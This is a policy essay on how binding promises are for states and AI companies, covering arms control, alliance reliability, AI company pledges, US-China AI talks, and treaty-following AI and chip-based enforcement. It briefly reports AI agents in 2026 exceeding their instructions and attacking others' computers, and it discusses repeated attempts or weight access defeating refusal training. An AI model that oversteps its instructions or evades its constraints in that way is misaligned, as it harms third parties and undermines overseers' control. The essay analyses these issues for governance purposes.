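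The two sides have lost more than the treaty's limits on their weapons. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks, points out that they also no longer exchange data about their forces or meet in the treaty's consultative commission, which makes them more likely to plan for the worst case. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* finds that both seem poised to deploy more weapons, even if they reach a new political agreement.

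The best explanation for the failure to extend New START is a shift in power outside the treaty, toward China. China has far fewer warheads than either party, but its arsenal is growing quickly, and any American limit agreed with Russia also restricts the United States against China. An American official told a disarmament conference in February that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. Russia also wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons. An agreement among five nuclear powers would be much harder to reach than one between two, because a change in any arsenal could upset the balance among the others.

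*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin called in late September for arms control talks with the US, saying they should have begun "yesterday". VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that on 19 October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the next month. Being willing to meet does not stop either side from building weapons in the meantime.

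### How the United States bound itself after 1945

Some powerful states have restrained themselves for much longer. The United States came out of the Second World War far richer than any other country and, until 1949, was the only one with nuclear weapons. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry explains why the United States chose to create institutions that limited its own freedom of action.

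Ikenberry argues that a victorious state knows its lead will shrink, so it has a reason to use that lead now to create an order that will still favour it later. Imposing that order by force would be expensive, and weaker states would resist. They will cooperate willingly only if they don't fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. The leader therefore joins institutions whose rules are hard to change and gives its partners a say in decisions. For the United States, these institutions included NATO, the International Monetary Fund and a common set of trade rules. Ikenberry thinks democracy made American restraint more believable, because allies could watch the policy debate in Washington and try to influence it.

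On this account, the institutions make power less useful to whoever holds it, and they give the leader something to lose because its partners can stop cooperating. A leader benefits most from this when it expects its power to decline, since the same rules will protect it later. It has no such reason to bind itself if it expects its advantage to grow without limit.

Critics such as Randall Schweller attribute Western cooperation more to the Soviet threat than to institutions. The United States needed allies against Moscow, and those allies had no one else to protect them. This explains much of the cooperation during the Cold War, but NATO has outlasted the Soviet Union by more than three decades. A harder objection for Ikenberry is that allies could never fully rely on American restraint. The United States set rules aside when they became too burdensome. It stopped exchanging dollars for gold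 in 1971, which ended a central promise of the post-war monetary system, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. American governments also considered leaving Europe throughout the 1950s, and in the early 1960s they used the threat of leaving to stop France and West Germany from acting more independently.

Strains on international commitments have grown in recent years. Since 2019, the United States has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of its judges, so a government that loses a trade dispute can often avoid a final ruling. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* lists other strains, including Joe Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan without consulting partners and Donald Trump's talk of annexing Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. However, it argues that America's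 core allies are not responding with the widespread hedging that many people predict.

The American case supports the claim that a leading state can bind itself while it still needs others and expects to need them more later. It is weaker evidence about how a state with a decisive strategic advantage would act, because the United States could not have been sure of getting its way by force even during its nuclear monopoly. It had few bombs at first and faced a very large Soviet army.

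### How often allies keep their word

The best statistics on promises between states concern military alliances, because a war shows whether allies do what they promised. Studies from the 1980s suggested that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell pointed out in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that many of these allies had not promised to fight in those wars, because some treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region and others require only consultation. They compared what states did in wars between 1816 and 1945 with what each treaty required, and found that states honoured 74.5% of alliances.

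In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended this approach through 2003, and the share of promises honoured fell to 50%. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) examines their data on defence alliances, whose members promise to help an ally under attack. States honoured 41% of these promises, equivalent to 42 of the 102 cases. Storm also gives a rate of 13.95% without stating its period, but it matches 6 of the 43 cases after 1945. If that is the period, states honoured 36 of the 59 earlier promises, or 61%.

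Storm doubts that alliances became so unreliable. In the data, an ally counts as helping only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths, and by this standard the United States kept none of its alliance promises after 1945. The 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, counts as a failure even though American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys and the islands did not fall. In the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, the United States had promised to defend both sides, so keeping one promise would have meant breaking the other.

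Wars also test an unusual sample of alliances. They tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19% of those active afterwards. Reliable alliances may deter attacks, which keeps them out of the statistics. For example, if members would honour 80 firm alliances 90% of the time and 20 doubtful ones 20% of the time, they would honour 76% of the 100 on average. But if enemies attack 5% of the firm alliances and half of the doubtful ones, the sample will contain 4 firm and 10 doubtful alliances, and the measured rate of kept promises will be only 40%.

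*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the newest estimate, which falls between the others. It finds that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over two centuries. The rate was lower after 1945, especially for alliances with more than two members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure among those larger alliances. A range of 50% to 75% is therefore reasonable for the whole period, but there is too little evidence since 1945 to give a confident figure for those years.

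*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* notes that changes in an ally's military strength, in either direction, were among the strongest predictors of alliance violations in an earlier study by Leeds, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003). A state that has grown stronger may no longer need the alliance, and one that has grown weaker may be unable to help. But this finding concerns promises to fight, which require great sacrifice to keep. States may find promises of restraint easier to keep, or they may break them more often because they can do so in secret.

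### Do states promise only what they would do anyway?

A high compliance rate would prove little if states mostly promised things they intended to do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, raised this objection against scholars who had found that states generally keep treaties with little enforcement. They imagine a school board member who has cut music budgets, hears few wrong notes at concerts, and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break.

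Downs and his co-authors therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.95, threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to enforce a cut of 5%. Even a threat to return to them permanently can't enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

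A treaty's depth can also change while its words stay the same. If two governments promise not to build a weapon that neither can yet build, they will comply without giving anything up. The promise becomes deep only when one of them learns how to build it, so years of compliance before then are weak evidence of what either government will do afterwards. China's promise on Hong Kong likewise required less of Beijing while the territory was calm than during the protests.

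Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, defend the opposite view. They think nobody can measure how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the violations against the compliance. So they assume that states tend to keep treaties, and give practical reasons for this assumption. Governments have limited time to recalculate whether a treaty still benefits them, so officials usually follow the existing rule, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to work hard to persuade others. States also choose which treaties to join, and long negotiations can change what officials think their country's interests are.

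On this view, most breaches come from unclear terms, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes that a government couldn't control. The remedies are better ways of settling disputes, practical help and more openness. For example, the United States and Russia both missed a 2012 deadline for destroying their declared stocks of chemical weapons, largely because the work was slow and expensive. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished, and the United States did so in 2023. Sanctions would probably not have made either of them finish much sooner.

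These remedies would not have helped the Lakota or Ukraine, because in each case the stronger party could have kept its promise and chose not to. Chayes and Chayes offer good advice for running a treaty whose members still want it to work, but Downs and his co-authors are more useful for judging whether a treaty will hold when one member would gain a great deal by breaking it. A negotiator may need both, because a party that treats an honest mistake as a betrayal could destroy an agreement worth keeping.

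States can also comply fully with a treaty that fails to achieve its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues studied whether treaties had their intended effects. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They analyzed the 82 better ones more closely and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance.

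In other fields, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed able to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommend using it more widely. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a similar review, counts legal penalties, fines and public criticism as enforcement.

The finding about enforcement supports Downs and his co-authors. But Hoffman's team also found that effective treaties worked mainly by changing norms and expectations rather than through long legal processes, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would expect. The study can't settle the argument, because governments that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept enforcement. A negotiator also can't infer from an average across many treaties whether a penalty will still work once the state facing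 it has become much stronger than the states that must impose it.

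## What AI companies and governments have promised so far

Companies, unlike states, are subject to courts, so someone could in principle sue an AI company that broke a promise. But AI companies have made most of their promises about safety and sharing to the public, which gives nobody in particular the right to sue.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

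No rival gave OpenAI anything in return, so the promise is not a contract. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to building AGI. It has never announced that anyone met the conditions, although Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, now competes with it for the lead. OpenAI's board did approach Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, after dismissing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the companies did not merge and Altman returned within days.

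The suggested trigger would also fail in a close race. If three companies each had a 30% chance of building AGI first within two years, none of them would reach "better than even", so nobody would have to stop.

### The cap on investors' profits

In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

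Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would drop the cap. He said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. The restructuring that followed in October 2025 gave OpenAI an ordinary share structure, in which the nonprofit holds about 26%. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

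An invented example shows who gains from the change. Suppose investors had put in $60 billion, all of it capped at 100 times, so that they could take the first $6 trillion. Leaving aside the right to extra shares and any later dilution, the nonprofit would get:

| Final value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
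| $8 trillion | $2 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $44 trillion | $13 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is very successful, but far worse if its success is extreme, which is the case the cap was meant for.

Everyone else would have benefited from the cap but had no say in removing it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they supervise charities, and they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. These conditions are more enforceable than anything in the charter, but they didn't restore the cap.

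Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The trial therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken an enforceable promise. Musk said he would appeal. Time limits can make such promises harder to enforce, because a company can move away from its original purpose in small steps, and a donor who waits for a clear breach may find that the period for suing began years earlier.

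### A contract to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a firmer version of the same idea. Long before becoming very rich, an AI company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits that were enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, which has brackets like income tax, the company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

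If world output is $100 trillion, a company that earns $5 trillion would owe $9 billion on the second band and $800 billion on the third, a total of about 16% of its profits. A company that earns $100 billion would owe nothing. No company has earned 1% of world output, so signing costs very little today, and a company might sign to please its staff or the public. Forethought favours deals made before anyone knows who will win for the same reason.

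The clause has several legal weaknesses. A promise to donate usually isn't enforceable unless the other side gives something in return, so the company would need a binding contract with a partner who had a motive to sue. The company and that partner could later agree to cancel the contract, even though neither is the intended beneficiary. Shareholders might also object. American courts give directors wide freedom to donate company money, but the cases have mostly involved modest gifts, not a sixth of all profits.

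A company could also avoid reporting a windfall by reinvesting everything it earned in data centres, while controlling more and more of the economy. Or it could move the business into a subsidiary that hadn't signed. A contract could cover both methods if its drafters thought of them, but it can't ensure that a court will be able to collect $809 billion from a company whose profits are as large as a major country's economy. No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause.

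### Scoring the pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on their systems' abilities. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies said they meant to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

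*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, based on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights well but disclose little because describing a defence can help an attacker. The zeros therefore show that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are keeping this promise, which is nearly as bad for a rival deciding whether to trust them as knowing they had broken it.

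At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, made a stronger promise. Each would publish a safety framework defining the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025.

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a safety framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. The grades measure the quality of the written plans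 but can't show whether a company would cancel a valuable model, and a vague framework makes it easier for a company to avoid having to cancel one.

In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without the usual safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation and faced no other consequences.

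A pledge can also shrink relative to a company's resources without anyone breaking it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of its 2023 stock is less than 1% of what it has in 2026. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received its share. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the promise.

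### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint by an AI company in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. It promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, until the safeguards caught up. The third version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

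Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Instead, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and it listed the measures it thought the whole industry should adopt.

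Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told TIME that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the technology. He also worried that without a fixed threshold for raising the alarm, danger could build up gradually and never trigger a response. Other critics complained that the company had withdrawn the promise just as keeping it might have begun to require a sacrifice. While Anthropic's models were too weak to require a pause, the promise had been shallow in the sense used earlier for treaties.

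Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but competitors were racing in 2023 too, so it also implies that the company should never have made the promise. The new condition has the same flaw as the trigger in OpenAI's charter. When three companies are roughly level, each can truthfully say it has no significant lead, so none of them pauses. A promise to stop if the other leading companies also stop would have answered the objection about careless competitors and still committed Anthropic to something.

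AI companies sometimes pause training for their own reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some training in the summer of 2026 after AI agents exceeded their instructions. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The companies had an immediate interest in these pauses because their own systems were attacking other people's computers. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that the companies would stop for a risk that fell mainly on others, or for long enough to lose their competitive position.

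### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Sam Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

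Evaluators who work inside a company can see much that public reports leave out, so this promise could make other promises easier to check. It is also easy to keep, since neither company has to delay anything. But a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave, and a promise to match a rival is only as strong as the rival's own promise. If Anthropic gave its evaluators less access, OpenAI could do the same and still say that it had kept its word.

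Companies would have to give up much more for the second step, and not all of them want it. Within days, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If two companies slow down and a third doesn't, the third gains customers and perhaps the lead.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

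Competition law makes a coordinated slowdown harder. Any company may slow down alone, but an agreement between rivals to delay products resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output. America's Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. The European Union can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

Authorities have treated agreements to slow innovation as an offence. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled by promising not to do so again. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

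AI companies could reply that those agreements held back a safer product, whereas theirs would hold back a dangerous one. American courts might not accept this argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a professional association's ban on engineers competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, and that it should take such arguments to Congress.

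An agreement's legal risk depends on its form. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which all developers pause the relevant work whenever one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. It considers four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails, or follow a legal requirement. The agreement between developers raises the most obvious competition problem, and the legal requirement the least.

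Companies can cooperate in some ways that carry less risk under competition law. They can share methods for testing models and let each company decide alone what to do about the results. They can also jointly lobby for a law that slows them all, since American law protects such lobbying. The US government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against competition claims over what they do under the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

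The more lasting problem is that courts don't enforce illegal agreements. If a pause broke competition law, a company that kept to it could be fined, while one that secretly kept training could argue that the contract was void. The companies would have to enforce the pause themselves, as cartels do. So a government that wants companies to slow down together probably has to authorise the agreement, as well as support it publicly.

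### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. SpaceX had merged with the AI developer xAI earlier that year. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

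Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that a later meeting at the White House added deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and is to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from unexpectedly getting into digital or technical systems. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due, and an independent board committee must have met to review whether the company is following the accord.

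These dates improve on the original text because anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. Judging whether the audit is meaningful will be much harder. The companies set the standards themselves, and they may hire the auditor a month before those standards exist. The board committee could also meet before there is much to review. An auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient, unless someone else can dismiss it or read its full report.

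The government has some informal power to enforce the accord because it buys AI systems and controls exports. A company that ignored the accord might lose the government's favour, which could be a stronger motive to comply than a small fine. But this depends on what the president wants at the time, and he may care more about beating China than about a late audit.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

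China's commerce ministry said the US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November, but either government can keep their promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" by attending a meeting.

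The channel could matter more, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would call for using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That would start to define which incidents qualify, though each government would still judge for itself what counts as a threat.

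The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on how the channel might be used. If AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the first government could show that it hadn't ordered an attack. A quick call might prevent retaliation. After an accident, both sides would want that, so a promise to call could be largely self-enforcing. The promise would fail after a deliberate attack, because the attacker would call with the same denial. Frequent, honest warnings about small incidents would make a later denial more believable, which is a reason to define "incident" broadly.

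In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Days earlier, the US had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and China had threatened to respond.

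The understanding on human control of military AI, which Bessent announced after that meeting, also lacks detail. China's foreign ministry said the technology should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The American government has not explained whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, one approval could cover a thousand attacks chosen by machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but more clearly defined promise that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

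The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to be no public account of its results, and it isn't clear that the round took place. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in a Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the round cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, Reuters reported.

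Even a successful round of talks would probably produce something modest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chan thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because Trump is confident that America is ahead. By Forethought's figures, that confidence makes a larger bargain harder, because a side that is sure of winning would demand nearly everything.

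### Where law has turned pledges into duties

Several governments now require some of what companies had promised voluntarily:

| Law | What developers of the most powerful models must do | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
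| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has gone further in one respect, by requiring outside audits. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised audits, but a legal duty would still bind them if they changed their minds.

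For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the highest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine would be 0.002% of turnover. The EU's fine has an advantage over a fixed bond because it grows with the company, but it still might not deter a company that expected to gain $2 billion by skipping a test and releasing a model early, especially if the company thought it might escape notice. The Commission's power to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market is probably the greater threat. In California and New York, the damage to a company's reputation from an official finding is likely to matter more than the fine.

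California's law comes closest to making an earlier promise binding. The Seoul frameworks were voluntary, but large developers in California must now follow the frameworks they publish. But because companies write these frameworks themselves, they can benefit from vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that the text was ambiguous.

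A company can also rewrite its promises. Under California's law, a developer that makes an important change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to keep the old promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and the law gave nobody the power to stop it. New York's legislators originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have bound companies whatever their own policies said. The final version relies on disclosure instead, as California's law does.

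Older laws against deception can also make a public promise binding. In 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating that order. An AI company that claimed to run safety tests but didn't could face a similar case. A company that openly abandons a promise is much less likely to face one, because it hasn't deceived anyone.

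The state laws may not last either. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws with a weaker national one. The large AI companies could lobby for a weaker national law, and they will have more money to do so if their profits grow as fast as they expect.

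## Using AI systems and hardware to enforce agreements

A law binds an AI company only until a legislature repeals it, and no legislature has authority over sovereign states. Some researchers therefore want to build a machine that would hold a party to its promise even after the party changed its mind.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

Governments and companies act through people, and a promise sometimes holds because officials or soldiers refuse to carry out an order to break it. If AI agents replace those people, this protection disappears unless someone builds it into the agents. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their profits. One company could tell an agent to make that company's shareholders as rich as possible, and the agent could earn money outside the company and send it straight to them. That money would never appear in the company's accounts as profit, so the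 partner would get no share of it.

LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) credits Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues with the idea of law-following AI, meaning agents designed to obey human laws. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to states. A treaty-following agent does what its government asks, except where this would breach a treaty the parties have chosen. If two governments promised not to attack each other's power grids, their agents would refuse to plan such an attack. Developers already train models to follow a written description of how they should behave, which could include a treaty.

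Maas and Olasunkanmi hope such agents could enforce promises to share the benefits of AI. This would address the weakest point of the deal between two powers to split 10,000 units, since the winner could hardly keep everything if the agents running its economy refused to help. Maas and Olasunkanmi also want international law to treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government couldn't blame the agent for a breach.

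A refusal binds a government only if the government needs the agent. A ministry that can break the treaty with its own staff or older software loses little when a new model refuses. Refusals must also be reliable, which Patell and Guest call an unsolved technical problem. If a model refuses a forbidden request 99% of the time, someone who tries 100 independent versions of the request has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also easily undo its refusal training, and the government the treaty is meant to bind may well hold them.

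A rival would have to confirm that the known models refuse, that nobody has altered them since the last check, and that no hidden models exist without the constraint. Measuring how much computing power a data centre uses is easier than predicting how a model will behave in a future crisis. Even a model that never broke the treaty could weaken it by accident. It might refuse to design a missile defence but invent a civilian sensor that engineers could build into one. Banning all such research would lose much of AI's value.

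AI systems also help build their successors, so each one would have to refuse to build a successor without the constraint. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing it on intact, the constraint has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 36% chance of surviving twenty. Patell and Guest point out that a method for making the constraint permanent would also be dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to preserve malicious goals.

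They see more immediate use in a modest version, in which American developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the public documents describing how their models should behave. A government could still get around this, so for now it would be more a public pledge than a means of enforcement.

### Chips that block forbidden uses

A lock might be easier to build into hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed technology that would put each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor to supervise it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two ways of using it in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In an inspection-based agreement, the second processor only produces evidence of what the chip has done. In a rule-based agreement, it stops the chip from doing anything forbidden, such as training a model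 above a certain size before the model has passed safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if every member of an agreed group, probably the major powers, had digitally signed them.

Inspection alone leaves a government free to break the agreement suddenly, as in the earlier example of the expelled inspectors. If the rules are built into the chips, the government must first defeat the protection or manufacture chips without it, which gives the other parties time to react.

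Aarne and Petrie nonetheless think that an inspection-based agreement would probably be more stable. If one side openly leaves, the other can leave at once, so neither gets far ahead. In a rule-based agreement, a side that had secretly learned to unlock its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked, and could refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. If AI ability doubles every four months, a one-month head start gives an advantage of about 19%, but if the rival needs eight months to unlock its own chips, the cheating side becomes four times as capable. Rules in the chips would be the better choice if a breach lasting only hours could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie don't find very plausible at present.

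Aarne and Petrie also argue that fear of catastrophe could hold either kind of agreement together. In a simplified version of their calculation, keeping today's balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Whoever breaks the agreement first wins 75% of the races that don't end in catastrophe. Breaking it is therefore worth 1.125 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and both sides keep the agreement if they think a race has more than about an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe. Their own estimate is about 10%. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If winning were worth 2 and the first side to break the agreement won 90% of the races that didn't end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 44%.

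Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Experts have long suspected America's National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards on purpose, and a foreign government would fear something similar in a chip. Two rival blocs could each supply a supervising processor, and the chip would shut down if the processors gave conflicting results. Each bloc could also design the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures strong.

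Writing the rules may be harder than enforcing them, because a chip has access to a calculation but not to its purpose. It would have difficulty detecting that it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone carried a parcel or a bomb. Limits on the size of training runs are therefore more practical than a ban on aggressive uses. The chips already in use don't have the technology, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it may take several years to develop.

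Negotiators would probably disagree about what the chips should be used to guarantee. A state that is behind in AI would want to protect the balance of power itself, for instance through a licence system that let each bloc switch off much of the other's computing power. The leader would rather promise only that its AI won't threaten other countries' survival, because that would let it keep its lead. Aarne and Petrie warn that the narrower promise gets weaker with time. By the time someone invents an unforeseen way to neutralise nuclear weapons, the state that is behind may have too little influence to demand a new rule, so it should press for the broader guarantee early.

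### Automatic retaliation

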